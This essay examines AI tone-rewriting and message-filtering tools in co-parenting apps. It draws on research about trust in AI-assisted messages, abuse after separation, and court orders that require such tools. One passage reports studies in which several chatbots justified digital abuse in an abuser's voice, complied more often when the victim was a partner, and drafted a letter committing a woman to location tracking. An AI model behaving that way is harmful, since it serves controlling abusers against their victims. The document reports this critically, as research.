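Suppose Dan, who used to call Ruth useless, now writes, "Thanks for letting me know. I'll bring the inhaler on Friday." Ruth may be relieved, but she may also wonder who wrote it. TalkingParents, which sells a rewriting tool, has published advice by Andrews, a family therapist, for parents in her position. The advice begins with what these parents tend to think: "This doesn't even sound like them." Some feel that the calm is hiding what is really going on, and some worry that a court will never see it.

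Andrews accepts parents' doubts, agreeing that AI can change someone's tone without changing anything else. A parent who writes supportively about after-school activities may still block the child's enrolment, while one who writes badly may always do what they agreed to do. Andrews therefore advises parents to "read for logistics, not tone". For Ruth, this means picking out the times, requests and decisions in Dan's message, answering those briefly, and keeping a private record of what he agreed to and what he then did.

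Andrews also argues that calmer messages help even if the sender doesn't mean them. Ruth may dread the app less, dwell less on old messages, and get drawn into fewer arguments, which leaves her more energy for her son. "Peace is a resource," Andrews writes, and parents needn't turn it down just because it came from AI.

The article cites no research for this claim, but part of it hardly needs any, because an insult that never arrives can't upset anyone. It is doubtful whether a polite message still does any good once the reader suspects it isn't genuine, and the parents Andrews is addressing already suspect that.

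### Using AI and being suspected of it

Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) separated these two things in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*. They had 219 pairs of online workers discuss a policy issue by text message, and randomly assigned who could use smart replies, the short ready-made answers that Google's software suggests. Smart replies made up about 14% of all messages, but participants couldn't see which of their partner's messages were smart replies.

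The more smart replies people sent, the more cooperative their partners rated them and the closer the partners felt to them. The partners also wrote more positive messages in return, even when the researchers excluded the partners' own smart replies. This is good evidence for Andrews's argument, since the recipients responded well to friendly words supplied by a machine.

Suspicion had the opposite association. After the conversation, participants rated how often they thought their partner had used smart replies. The more they suspected it, the less cooperative and the more domineering they found the partner, regardless of how often the partner had actually used them. Their guesses were also poor, correlating with actual use at only 0.22, where 1 would be perfect. The experiment randomised access to smart replies but couldn't randomise suspicion, so some participants may have disliked their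 partner first and then attributed the person's manner to AI.

An older set of experiments partly dealt with that problem. Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019), in a paper also titled *AI-Mediated Communication*, asked people how far they would trust Airbnb hosts based on short profiles. People had written every profile, but the researchers told some participants otherwise. Participants who believed that AI had written all of the profiles gave the hosts an average of 66.6 out of 100, the same as participants who believed that the hosts had written them.

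Distrust appeared when participants believed they were seeing a mixture of human-written and AI-generated profiles. In one group, hosts whose profiles seemed "definitely human-written" scored 78.3 on average, compared with 61.7 for those whose profiles seemed "definitely AI-generated". That gap has the same weakness as the suspicion ratings in the smart-reply experiment. A fairer comparison used profiles that earlier readers had found AI-like. Believing in a mixture lowered their hosts' scores by three to five points relative to the other hosts, a modest but undeserved penalty.

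Ruth is also reading a mixture. Dan's calm messages are in the same thread as years of angry ones, and she may think he writes some of the new ones himself. The all-AI result suggests that she might mind less if she knew every message from both of them went through the same tool, since AI help would then be no reason to think worse of Dan in particular.

Both papers are now dated. Smart replies were a few words long, the profile-writing AI did not exist, and few participants can have had much experience with software that could write a convincing apology.

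### Known, unknown and possible AI help

*Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025) reports a newer experiment with 647 Americans. Each read an email from someone called Alex, which might be a thank-you note from a friend, an application for a nanny's job, a cover letter or feedback on a project. Some participants then learned something about who had written it, while others learned nothing, and all rated Alex on ten qualities such as sincerity and thoughtfulness. The table gives the average ratings, where 0 is roughly the average for the whole experiment.

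| What participants knew | Impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote the email unaided | 0.39 |
| AI may or may not have written it | 0.13 |
| AI wrote all of it | −0.94 |

People who heard nothing about AI judged Alex just as kindly as people who knew that Alex had written every word. The first group apparently never thought of AI, although 46% of the participants had used it for a message in the previous two weeks. Reminding people that Alex might have used AI lowered their opinion a little, and knowing that Alex had used it lowered their opinion a great deal.

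Zhu and Molnar treat an uncertain reader's impression as an average of the impressions formed by readers who know AI wrote the message and readers who know it didn't, weighted by how likely the uncertain reader thinks each case is. On that assumption, participants in the uncertain group acted as if there was about a 19% chance that AI had written the email. They had never heard from Alex before, whereas Ruth can compare Dan's new messages with years of old ones and might put the chance at 80%. The same calculation would then give Dan a score of about −0.67, much nearer the bottom of the table than the top.

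This probably overstates the damage. In the worst case, participants learned that Alex had sent the AI's text unchanged, whereas Dan may have edited his. Also, none of the four emails was part of a quarrel.

The most useful evidence on quarrels comes from *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, by Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues. Participants imagined planning a neighbourhood fair with a friend, John. The plan was poorly received, and John sent a text either apologising for his part or blaming the participant. Some texts carried the label "parts of this message were written with the help of AI".

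In the first study, 119 people judged how likely a warm person and a cold person would each be to send such a message. The researchers converted the answers into a score from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means the message gives no evidence of which kind of person sent it. An apology scored 0.75 without the label, so people took it as fairly good evidence of warmth, but only 0.50 with it. A blaming message scored 0.39 without the label and 0.50 with it, a difference that could have been due to chance.

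In the second study, 280 people rated John's warmth from 1 to 7, and some read a message of thanks or a boast instead. The label cut his score from 5.83 to 4.75 when he apologised and from 5.59 to 4.76 when he thanked them. When he blamed them, it made no significant difference (4.08 without it, 4.22 with it). If the same holds for parents, Dan risks more by using AI to apologise for being late than Ruth does by using it to complain.

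Most participants thought that John had needed help finding the words, was dealing with a sensitive subject or was short of time. Only nine of their 145 explanations reflected badly on his character. But John was a friend, and few parents in a custody dispute would judge each other so generously.

Other researchers have found the same weakness in AI-assisted apologies. Collins, in *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds*, describes six University of Kent studies in which nearly 4,000 people in Britain judged AI use most harshly in love letters, apologies and wedding vows. Zhu and Molnar cite an experiment by Glikson and Asscher in which people thought an AI-assisted apology less sincere and were less willing to forgive the sender. The harm was smaller if the AI had only translated the apology or corrected its grammar. Tone rewriting changes a message more than translation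 or grammar correction does. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) found an "AI penalty" for messages that people wrote with AI help as well as for those that AI wrote alone.

### Is AI help a shortcut or an effort?

*From Content to Strategy* (2026) interviewed people who had all asked AI for advice on communicating. Most saw it as a sign of effort when other people did the same. One participant almost cried on discovering that her mother had been asking AI how to communicate with her. A few disliked the idea, and one called it "a perfunctory act".

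When money is at stake, people don't seem to become much warier of a writer who had help from AI. *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency* describes two trust-game experiments in which people read a message and then decided how far to trust its writer with real money. For the most part, they trusted writers no less after learning that AI had helped.

Secrecy may also matter less than one would expect. According to PsyPost's *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI assisted communication*, participants who compared open and secret AI use rated open use more acceptable (3.41 versus 2.72 out of 5). When other participants judged only one of the two, the difference was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

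People probably disagree largely because they make different assumptions about what the sender would have done without AI. Using AI is a shortcut if Dan would otherwise have written a heartfelt apology, but an effort to be civil if he would have sent another insult. The experiments with labels mostly compare an AI-assisted message with the same words from an unaided writer, but Ruth is more likely to compare Dan's new messages with his old ones.

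We can make a rough version of her comparison using the ratings of John. Readers rated him as warmer when he sent an AI-labelled apology (4.75) than when he sent blame that he had apparently written himself (4.08), although the two groups had read slightly different stories. This supports Andrews. Dan's apology may lose much of its value once Ruth knows that AI helped him, but she may still think better of him than if he had sent an honest insult.

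### Empathy Fog

Knowing that Dan used AI wouldn't tell Ruth how much effort he had put into the message. In *Toward Needs-Conscious Design*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2025) call this uncertainty "Empathy Fog". They interviewed 14 certified trainers in Nonviolent Communication, the method behind the couples' chat app SpeakSoftly. They also asked 13 users of online messaging to keep a diary for six days and then sketch tools that would help or hinder empathy. One trainer said of the spread of AI, "there's a part of me that doubts it's even you". Another liked the idea of AI translating hurtful language into something kinder, but thought it would be pointless if one AI ended up talking to another.

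A recipient who suspects that AI wrote a message can't tell whether the sender chose the words with care or sent something like an auto-reply, whether they gave the recipient any real attention, or whether the feelings in the message are theirs. Suppose Dan sends Ruth the message "I'm sorry I was late. I know how much he looks forward to Fridays." He may have spent half an hour on it and used AI only to tidy the last sentence. Or he may have typed "sorry, traffic" and tapped a button, in which case the AI added the thought about Fridays, which may never have crossed his mind. Ruth sees the same two sentences either way, and a "written with AI" label wouldn't help her tell which happened.

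Wolfe and colleagues argue that senders can become uncertain too. People tend to grow closer to those they make an effort for, so a sender who skips the effort may be unsure how much they have put into the relationship. The researchers would rather have AI help people work out what they feel before they write. Their argument is based on interviews and sketches, and they didn't measure how often recipients feel uncertain or what recipients do about it. They also studied people who wanted to feel connected, which many separated parents don't.

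People who send messages with AI help also limit what they want it to do. In *From Text to Self* (Fu, Foell and colleagues, 2024), 14 people used AI writing tools on real messages for a week and completed 274 diary entries. They felt more confident and liked having help to find precise words, but they complained that the tools' writing was long-winded, unnatural and too emotional. They found AI more suitable for formal relationships than informal ones, and more useful when the stakes were high. According to Chan and colleagues' summary of the study, users also strongly opposed AI replying on their behalf and preferred something like a "wise friend" or a "communication coach".

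Messages between separated parents often have a lot at stake, and parents who follow the usual advice keep them fairly formal, so this should be one of the more acceptable uses of AI rewriting. A rewrite that sticks to the dentist's appointment fits what these users wanted, while one that adds sympathy for Ruth's difficult mornings has the excess emotion they complained about. But these users already used such tools and were judging messages they had sent themselves, so their views are a poor guide to what Ruth would accept from Dan.

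### Why calm wording loses its value as evidence

Before AI rewriting tools, a parent who had just been insulted usually had to hold back to send a calm reply. They might write the angry version, delete it, go for a walk and try again. This is hard for anyone, but people with little self-control managed it less often, so a calm reply was evidence of restraint. It wasn't proof, because a parent could have a lawyer or a sister write the reply, but that meant paying or asking a favour.

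A rewriting tool removes most of the effort of writing a calm message. Hot-tempered parents benefit most, since self-controlled parents usually wrote calmly already. As a made-up example, suppose there are equal numbers of self-controlled and hot-tempered parents, all provoked in the same way.

| | Before the tool | After the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Self-controlled parents who reply calmly | 80% | 95% |
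| Hot-tempered parents who reply calmly | 20% | 70% |
| Chance that a calm reply came from a self-controlled parent | 80% | 58% |
| Chance that an insult came from a self-controlled parent | 20% | 14% |

A recipient who can't tell which calm replies were written with AI help has to apply the 58% to all of them. A parent who has never used the tool and spent an hour controlling her anger gets no more credit than one who used it. Insults become slightly better evidence of a bad temper, because almost anyone who wanted to avoid sending one could have.

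*Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2024) defines a "mental proof" as something people do in the open to show others what is in their minds, such as their intentions or values. AI can weaken these proofs by making it easier to decide what to say. People need them most where trust is low and nobody can easily enforce honesty, as with separated parents in a dispute.

The best field evidence comes from job applications. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs. In April 2023 the site gave some members a tool that wrote a cover letter for a particular job with one click. Employers couldn't see who had used it. Before then, employers could take a letter that closely matched the job as a sign of effort, and workers who wrote such letters were more likely to hear back.

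The researchers examined over five million letters. After the launch, the correlation between how well a letter matched the job and whether the employer got in touch fell by 52%. It also fell for letters that workers wrote without the tool. Some of those workers may have used ChatGPT instead, but employers couldn't tell them from the ones who had written their own letters. Employers relied more on workers' track records, and the correlation between a worker's reputation score and whether the employer got in touch rose by 22%.

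It is less clear how much harm this does. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin (2025) used data from the same website to simulate a market in which letters gave no indication of ability. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. But Cui and colleagues found no change in the number of jobs filled or completed in the months after the launch, so employers may have coped fairly well by looking at past work.

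Their response is much the same as Andrews's advice to judge a co-parent's behaviour over time. Ruth can follow this advice more easily than an employer can, because she has known Dan for years and will see on Friday whether he is late. But the advice is harder on a parent who has really changed. Cui and colleagues warn that relying on track records may favour established workers over newcomers. A reformed parent is worse off than a newcomer because his track record is bad. If Dan has changed, a few thoughtful messages might once have persuaded Ruth to give him another chance, but now he may need to be on time every Friday for months.

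Readers of private messages may not adjust as quickly as employers did. Zhu and Molnar's participants gave Alex full credit unless somebody mentioned AI. The parents most likely to lose credit are therefore those whose former partners have begun to suspect AI. Because people are so bad at guessing whether AI wrote a message, some of those parents will have written every word themselves.

### Does sincerity matter if parents only need to coordinate?

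Andrews concludes that co-parents don't need to find out whether every message is sincere. If Dan writes that he will collect his son at five, Ruth and the boy need him to arrive at five, whether or not he resented typing "thanks".

This is right about Dan's feelings but not about his intentions. Ruth does need him to mean "five". If an AI has turned "I'll try for five" into "I'll be there at five", reading for logistics will mislead her, because the time now looks firm. She also can't recover what a rewrite has left out. If Dan's draft mentioned that he might have to work late and the final message doesn't, she can note every fact in it and her son may still be left waiting. She can get some protection by asking a direct question, such as "Can you definitely do five, and will you tell me by Thursday if that changes?" Dan then has to answer about the plan itself, even if AI helps him word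 the answer.

Dan's feelings matter when Ruth has to predict something their arrangements don't cover, such as whether he would return the favour if she gave up a weekend, or whether they could both sit through a school play. His angry texts were unpleasant, but they helped her make these predictions. If she can no longer learn much from his tone, she can try swapping one Friday and see what happens before she agrees to swap a fortnight in August.

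An apology is a harder case because it may contain no logistics. If Ruth ignores the regret in "I'm sorry I was late", the message tells her only that Dan was late, which she already knew. Khadpe and colleagues suggest that a stumbling apology may do more to repair a relationship than an eloquent one, though they didn't test this. If they are right, Dan would do better to ring her or send his own clumsy sentence without having the app rewrite it.

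Most of these mistakes would mean a wasted afternoon for Ruth or a favour that Dan never returns. A parent who has reason to fear the other risks much more by taking a calm message at face value.

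## What happens when one parent is abusive?

Abuse often continues in a different form after the victim leaves. *Post-Separation Parenting Apps in the Context of Family Violence* (Irving, 2024) cites a study by Davies and colleagues of 309 women who had left an abuser within the previous three years. Only 11.5% experienced no abuse after the separation, and about half were still experiencing it after three years. Mothers were over-represented among the women abused most often. A mother usually can't cut off contact by changing her phone number, as a woman without children can, because she has to keep communicating with the other parent.

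Much of this abuse is coercive control, a sustained pattern of domination through threats, monitoring, isolation or manipulation, with or without physical violence. In *Post-separation abuse*, Spearman, Hardesty and Campbell (2023) list technological harassment, stalking and threats among its tactics, and add that a legal system can help sustain them by failing to act. A co-parenting app gives an abusive parent a dependable way to reach the other parent, and judges sometimes order its use. It also gives the other parent a record of their communication and a way to keep the abuser's messages out of the rest of her phone. The best evidence on whether the benefit outweighs the harm comes from one small survey.

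### The mothers in Irving's survey

Irving analysed an anonymous survey of separated parents in Australia, New Zealand, the United States, Britain and Canada. Seven app developers agreed to send it to their users, and Australian charities and Facebook advertising helped find more parents. The survey drew 140 valid responses, 84 of them from women. Fifty of these women said the other parent had been controlling, abusive or violent towards them when using an app, and 39 of them still used one.

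The survey asked these 39 mothers whether the app had changed their stress, their safety, the level of conflict and how complicated their lives were. Irving put a mother in the benefit group if she reported at least one improvement and no worsening, and in the harm group if she reported at least one worsening and no improvement. The benefit group had 24 women and the harm group had nine. The other six fitted neither group because their answers were mixed, neutral or missing.

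All 24 mothers in the benefit group said the app had made life simpler. Of these, 22 had less stress, 15 felt safer and 13 had less conflict with the other parent. All nine in the harm group said the app had made life more complicated. Five reported more stress, five reported more conflict and five reported feeling less safe.

| | Benefit group (24) | Harm group (9) |
|---|---|---|
| Average years since separation | 3.0 | 6.9 |
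| Average level of conflict, from 0 to 10 | 6.7 | 9.3 |
| Described the relationship as fearful | 13 (54%) | 7 (78%) |
| Average number of types of app misuse, out of eight | 3.8 | 5.7 |
| Other parent sent inappropriate messages | 16 (67%) | 8 (89%) |
| Other parent used the app to check her whereabouts | 8 (33%) | 6 (67%) |
| Other parent entered false information | 9 (38%) | 7 (78%) |

These averages are means, although Irving calls some of them medians. Of the eight types of misuse in the survey, false information differed most between the groups. That is a discouraging result for tone tools, because a lie about who missed a handover can be polite.

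Irving suggests that the mothers in the harm group, who had been separated more than twice as long on average, may have been living with more entrenched coercive control. The greater fear in that group makes this plausible, but there are other explanations. A mother who moved from text messages to an app last year can still remember how bad the texts were, while one who separated seven years ago may have nothing recent to compare the app with. Some of the milder cases may also have stopped needing an app by then. Each mother answered the survey only once, so it can't show which explanation is right.

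The survey also doesn't show that apps help about three abused mothers in four. It had no questions about outcomes for former users, and eleven of the fifty women had stopped using an app. If it had harmed all eleven, the split would have been 24 to 20. Recruiting through app developers probably also overrepresented satisfied customers, and Irving analysed only women's answers, so the results don't cover abused fathers.

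### What the apps curbed and what got round them

Ten of the 24 mothers in the benefit group credited the apps with reducing unwanted interactions, particularly offensive language. One said that her app didn't allow expletives, flagged threatening language and prevented anyone from deleting sent messages. She said the father had become far more careful about how he approached her, and her anxiety had fallen significantly. Another felt much more at ease with an app that warned the sender about wording and then marked the message, apparently so that she could see there had been a warning.

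The message record probably helped as much as the language checks. Half of the benefit group mentioned it or its legal uses. One mother received fewer threats because the father knew that a judge or lawyer could read them, even though nobody was doing so at the time. Another forwarded an abusive message from the father to her lawyer, who asked the father's lawyer to make the abuse stop. A third mainly valued having some control over when she read his messages. Her former partner used to bombard her with texts and expect immediate answers, but now she opened the app several times a week, when she felt able to.

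Even mothers in this group described ways that fathers got round the protections. One father sent his insults as screenshots, which the app's language detection couldn't read. Another got rid of his phone to avoid using a court-ordered app. A third was so angry that he could no longer send long tirades that the mother had to give up some of the limits she had set. She still preferred the app, because "it's better than having my other modes of communication hijacked by him". One woman said that an app reduces the behaviour but doesn't end it.

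Current AI models can read text in an image, so an app could now catch the screenshots. The other two fathers were resisting the limits themselves, and better language detection wouldn't change that.

### When the polite message is the abuse

The mothers in the harm group wrote less about insults than about messages that looked harmless. One said the father asked questions that sounded like concern for the child but were a way to find out where she was. Another, who had been separated for fifteen years, said her child's father sent false information, took screenshots if she replied, and used her silence against her with the police or lawyers if she didn't.

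On Mother's Day, another mother received a lovely message from the former partner who, she says, raped her. It said how good a mother she was and how much her daughter loved her. She had wanted a peaceful day, and he knew that hearing from him would ruin her lunch with her daughter. She knew that the message would look good in court and that she would look unreasonable if she objected to it.

No tone-checker would have flagged that message. Software that rates friendliness would have counted it as a success, and a rewriting tool set to "considerate" might well have written it. The message was cruel because of the sender's history with her and the day he sent it, neither of which appears in the wording.

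Five of the nine mothers in the harm group said the other parent used the app to create a false record that flattered him or discredited her. The mother who received the Mother's Day message called her app's record "whatever parenting fantasy he wants to make up". Researchers had noticed this behaviour in other digital communication. *What's mum's password?*, by Dragiewicz, Woodlock and colleagues, drew on interviews with twelve Australian mothers about coercive control through technology. According to Irving, some of the fathers practised a "performative type of image management", writing messages that made them look like good parents or the mother look like a bad one, to influence future parenting arrangements.

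Irving and Boxall later interviewed 18 separated mothers for *Post-separation Parenting Apps as Tools for Control and Resistance* (2026) and identified record-keeping as a key mechanism of both control and resistance. An abusive father can write his messages for whoever may later read the record, and a mother can use the same record to document what he does or to deter him. Irving and Boxall also found that the legal setting in which parents start using an app affects how this works. That may partly explain the split in the survey. A mother whose lawyer follows the messages can explain at the time why a kind message frightened her, while a mother with no lawyer may have to explain years of messages at once to a stranger.

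### What AI rewriting could change

Irving published the survey in April 2024, before OurFamilyWizard added AI rewriting, so the mothers' experiences mostly come from apps where the abuser had to word polite messages himself. No study has yet followed abused parents who receive AI-softened messages. Claims about the effects are therefore mostly inference, some better supported than others.

The best-supported prediction is that victims would read fewer insults. Mothers reported this with the older tools, and a button that supplies calm wording should make restraint easier still, if the sender presses it. A father who enjoys frightening his children's mother has no reason to press it unless he is worried about who else might read the message. Rewriting may therefore appeal most to abusers who care about their image, whom the mothers in the harm group found hardest to expose. Irving also asks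 whether language tools might help abusive parents who want to change, such as men already attending behaviour-change programmes. That would be a real benefit, but nobody has tested it.

AI can also make pressure sound reasonable. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026) tested six chatbots in December 2025 by asking each one 1,600 times to justify digital abuse, such as tracking or threats, in the abuser's voice. Four of the six, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek Chat, refused less than 1% of the time. ChatGPT 5.2 refused 91% of the requests and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 97%. But when the researchers changed only the description of the victim, from a stranger or acquaintance to a wife, girlfriend or fiancée, ChatGPT complied 4.4 times as often and Claude 10.8 times as often.

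The researchers also found that all six systems refused almost every request when it opened with a notice about a European law on violence against women. The systems could evidently recognise the abuse but didn't treat it as abuse by default. All six are now a year old, and newer versions may behave differently. The test also used openly abusive requests, whereas a parent using a tone tool asks only for something calmer. A father might type, "I've got a right to know where you are when you've got my kids. Tell me or I'll find out." An AI might offer, "It would give me peace of mind if we could share our locations on the days we have the children." The rewrite makes the same demand, but the mother will now sound difficult if she says no.

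That rewrite is invented, and reports of abusers using AI in this way are still anecdotal. *Weaponising AI* (2025), a podcast episode with the writer Madison Griffiths, describes abusers who feed ChatGPT intimate details about their partners to produce "performance reviews" that shame those partners. In Rina's Newsletter, a coach reports that clients' controlling former partners now send beautifully written messages while still withholding child support and breaking court orders. Neither account shows how common this is, but the coach's description fits what mothers told Irving about polished messages sent before these tools existed.

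AI might also weaken a victim's own refusals. *Same violence, different answer* (Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026), a second study by the same team, comes closest to observing this. The team gave seven models a message from a woman whose boyfriend wanted to see her location at all times. She had refused at first but now blamed herself, and she asked for help writing a letter to apologise and agree. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 never wrote the letter in any of nine languages. The other five models wrote it in 30% of their English replies and 80% of their Chinese ones.

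Most of the English letters softened the woman's agreement by leaving out the self-blame and presenting location sharing as her own free choice, but they still committed her to it. In one reply to her, Gemini 3.5 Flash described her boyfriend's argument as a form of manipulation, then drafted a letter, the only part he would see, in which she turned on location sharing to help him feel at ease.

This woman had asked for help giving way, so the study doesn't show that a tone tool would weaken a refusal against its author's wishes, but one might. For example, a mother could type, "No. I'm not giving you my new address. Stop asking." A rewrite meant to sound more cooperative might say, "I'm not comfortable sharing my address just yet, but I appreciate your patience." Most former partners would still understand that as a refusal, but a controlling one would learn that the answer may change if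 he keeps asking, and he would also have a message in which she thanks him for his patience.

A tone tool could also protect the same mother. If the father is trying to provoke her into writing something he can screenshot, a tool that cuts her furious paragraph to "No, I won't be sharing my address" gives him very little to use. She needs a shorter refusal that is just as firm, so the terse style that TalkingParents offers would probably suit her better than a friendly one.

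### Threats and lost warning signs

Softening a message matters more if it hides a threat. *The Failure to Recognize Continuing Harm*, an article about domestic abuse and child contact cases, lists threats of violence, including death threats, among the common forms of abuse after separation, and reports that abuse has long been known to occur at handovers. *Coercive Control and Mother–Child Relationships* adds that the risk of homicide is highest immediately after a woman leaves. During that time, she may have to decide whether to hand over the children on the doorstep or in a supermarket car park, and whether to go alone.

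Messages can help her decide, particularly if they are getting worse. Suppose Mark, a father recently separated from Anna, sends her one message a week for a month. Anna uses a filter that removes everything except what she needs as a parent. Both columns are invented.

| Week | What Mark sends | What Anna sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "You forgot his PE kit again. Useless." | "Please remember his PE kit." |
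| 2 | "I know you're reading these. Answer me. What time on Friday?" | "What time on Friday?" |
| 3 | "Whose car was outside yours last night? Friday at five, and don't be clever about it." | "Friday at five." |
| 4 | "You're not taking my son off me. I'll make sure of that, whatever it costs. Have him ready at five." | "Please have him ready at five." |

The messages Anna sees could have come from any well-organised father. In the originals, Mark insults her, then mentions watching her house, then writes something that may be a threat. "Whatever it costs" could refer to lawyers' fees, but Anna might know at once that it doesn't because of something he said or did while they lived together, a history the filter has no access to.

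If Mark used a rewriting tool before sending his messages, it could hide the same change, and Anna would have no original to open. Andrews notes that when a co-parent starts using AI, threats can disappear along with the hostility. Mark might have calmed down, or he might have found a tool that removes the sentences that would have worried her.

All of this is inference. No study has shown that a victim misjudged the danger because AI had softened a message. Messages were never a complete guide to danger, since the fathers in Irving's harm group were already careful about what they wrote, and a man can turn up at the door without having threatened anyone in writing. But AI also helps men whose temper used to show in their messages to hide it.

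### Should a filter hide threats?

The best argument for filtering an abused parent's incoming messages is that she may otherwise not read them at all, and she might learn more from a filtered message than from an unread one. One mother in the harm group avoided communicating with her abuser as much as she could. Another described the notification sound as a signal for "control and abuse incoming". She said that even hearing it made her spiral, and that the upset affected her parenting and her new relationship.

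A hidden filter also avoids provoking the abuser. The father who could no longer send tirades took his anger out on the mother who had limited him. If she had used BestInterest's Solo Mode, which doesn't require the sender to know about the filter, he could have kept ranting while she read only the pick-up time. The victim also doesn't have to persuade her abuser to behave better, which she may have been trying to do for years.

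These arguments support hiding insults but not threats, because a threat often changes what its recipient should do next and an insult rarely does. Suppose a father writes, "If he's not home by six I'm coming round to get him," and the filter spares the mother some fear by delivering "Please have him home by six." She gets back at seven, thinking that an hour hardly matters, and finds him on the doorstep. He thinks she has defied a warning that she never saw, so hiding the threat has put her in more danger.

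BestInterest removes at least some threats, as in founder Sol Kennedy's example of the nine o'clock drop-off, but a parent can't tell from that example how the filter would treat a threat of violence.

A filter designed to let every threat through would still have to detect threats. That is easy with "I'll kill you" but much harder with "The new front door looks nice", which is threatening if the mother has never told the father where she lives. The wording isn't hostile, so a tool that removes only hostility would leave the sentence in, and she would see it. A filter that removes everything irrelevant to parenting might classify it as small talk and cut it. The mother separated for fifteen years made a similar point about human readers. She said that people without training in these tactics can't see the lies in what looks like innocent information about a child.

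A lawyer or therapist with access to the BestInterest log, or a friend using the mother's own phone, could solve part of this problem by reading the originals. They would need to know the history well enough to recognise the mention of the front door as a threat, and to check often. Somebody who reads the log only before a monthly appointment will find out about Friday's threat several weeks late.

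### What domestic-violence organisations advise

The advice from domestic-violence organisations is mostly about what an abuser can learn from an app, and less about how its messages sound. *Considerations for Judges and Supervised Visitation Providers*, a guide from the US National Network to End Domestic Violence's Safety Net project, asks courts to check how an app works before ordering anyone to use it. Its main concerns are practical:

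- Location: Survivors often switch off location services so that an abuser can't find them. An app that asks a parent to share a location at a scheduled handover is safer than one that needs location services on all the time.
- Devices: An abuser may have installed stalkerware, software that secretly monitors a phone. A web version lets the survivor use a library's or a friend's computer instead.
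- Passwords: A web version also lets an abuser who can guess her password log in from anywhere, so the app should require a second proof of identity, such as a code.
- Photographs: A picture of a child may carry hidden data about where and when someone took it. Free-standing tools can strip this out before a parent shares the picture.
- Stored data: The company should collect only what the app needs, explain who else can read it, and let parents delete it when the case is over.

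The guide doesn't discuss AI rewriting, but several of its concerns apply. It tells courts to find out whether other technology companies whose products form part of an app can read users' data. An app that sends messages to an outside AI supplier adds another such company, and a victim's first draft may contain things she decided not to tell her abuser, such as where she will be on Friday night. An incoming filter is meant to be hidden from the abuser, but if stalkerware shows him everything she does in the app, he can see that she reads only shortened versions of his messages.

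The guide recommends that when courts require a victim to use an app, they work with local domestic-violence programmes so that she has help with a safety plan. It also recommends that judges consider how much information they need. A court that wants proof of punctual handovers doesn't need to know where a mother is for the rest of the week.

The Safe & Together Institute's *Technology as a Tool of Coercive Control* warns that technology a court orders to protect survivors can become a channel for abuse. The organisation advises child-welfare workers to start with the abuser's behaviour and ask how his use of technology fits his wider pattern of control. This advice is useful for judging softened messages because it directs attention to behaviour that tone tools can't change. A worker who looks only at a month of courteous messages may think the father has reformed. Asking about the maintenance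 payments, the car outside the house and the questions about where the mother was on Saturday may show that only the tone of his messages has changed.

Payne and colleagues, who surveyed family-law professionals about these apps, urge caution with parents in high conflict, warning that "the cure could be worse than the disease". They suggest that professionals discuss how the parents would use an app and get both to agree not to use its features to intimidate each other. This advice is sensible when two angry parents both want to do better, but it offers little protection from a controlling parent, who can readily agree and look reasonable for doing so.

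Before switching on an AI filter, a mother could also work out with a domestic-violence advocate who will read the original messages, how often, and what that person should do about a threat that arrives at 11 p.m. They could decide which messages she will always read in full, starting with any that arrive in the day or two before a handover.

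## What can a court learn from softened messages?

A judge usually reads separated parents' messages months after they were sent, in an export that one parent has submitted. The export is good evidence of what each parent sent and when, but weaker evidence of what either parent is like, especially if AI rewrote the messages.

### Orders to use an app

In 2023, Smyth and colleagues described an emerging trend of judges requiring parents in high conflict to communicate only or mainly through an app, sometimes at the parents' request. They cited two Australian cases as examples, *Koyroyshs and Koyroyshs* (2020) and *Lenkov and Serada* (2021).

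Judges in North America make similar orders. In a case that reached the Louisiana Court of Appeal (2024), the trial judge had given the parents joint custody and ordered them to communicate only through OurFamilyWizard. Legal Matters Canada reports that a judge moved two parents from texting to the same app, writing that their toxic way of talking was "too well entrenched to expect genuine change". OurFamilyWizard says that judges in all 50 American states have ordered parents to use its app. But according to WomensLaw, a legal-information site for abuse survivors, some judges are reluctant to order it because they don't know the technology, doubt that they have the power, or think one parent can't afford the subscription.

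Many of these orders probably share wording, because the company supplies it. OurFamilyWizard (2025) offers American courts a model order that bans email, texts and phone calls between the parents except where the order allows them. It gives each parent 48 hours to answer anything that needs a reply, and lets the judge name lawyers, therapists and others who can look at the account. Parents must keep paying for the app until the youngest child turns 18 or a judge ends the arrangement. If one parent has a protection order against the other, a separate clause prevents use of the app from automatically breaching it.

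The order also makes the messages easy to use in court. Normally, someone who submits a document must first show that it is genuine, which lawyers call laying a foundation. Under the model order, the parents agree in advance that a court may receive the app's records "without further foundation or objection". This saves time, and there is usually little reason to doubt that the messages are genuine. OurFamilyWizard's *SLO Bar Presentation* (2024), a talk for Californian lawyers, describes the app's time-stamped, uneditable messages as "one court-admissible source of truth".

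A parent who has agreed that the records can be used as evidence can still dispute what they prove. If Dan's messages are polite, Ruth can accept that he sent every one but argue that they give a false picture of him.

### Orders to use a tone-checker

Some of this standard wording also requires parents to use a tone checker. WBASNY's *Improving Outcomes for Families* (2021), from the Women's Bar Association of the State of New York, includes an earlier model order that required both parents to add ToneMeter to their subscriptions and use it when writing. The 2025 version instead requires ToneMeter AI, the rewriting tool. It adds that parents may edit a suggestion before sending it and "retain full responsibility" for every message.

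The Jefferson County Circuit Court in Missouri includes nearly the same clause as an option in its *Order Regarding Parent Communications*, a form for judges to fill in. The form's approach to evidence is also a little more cautious, since a parent can file a written objection to the app's records. These documents are templates, so they don't show how often judges keep the tone clause or whether anyone has enforced it.

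The clause would be difficult to enforce. It requires parents to use the tool but not to accept its suggestions, and OurFamilyWizard keeps no log of who used its rewriting tool. If Dan sends an insult, the judge can't tell from the export whether he ignored a suggestion or never asked for one. Nor can the judge tell whether Dan wrote his gracious messages himself.

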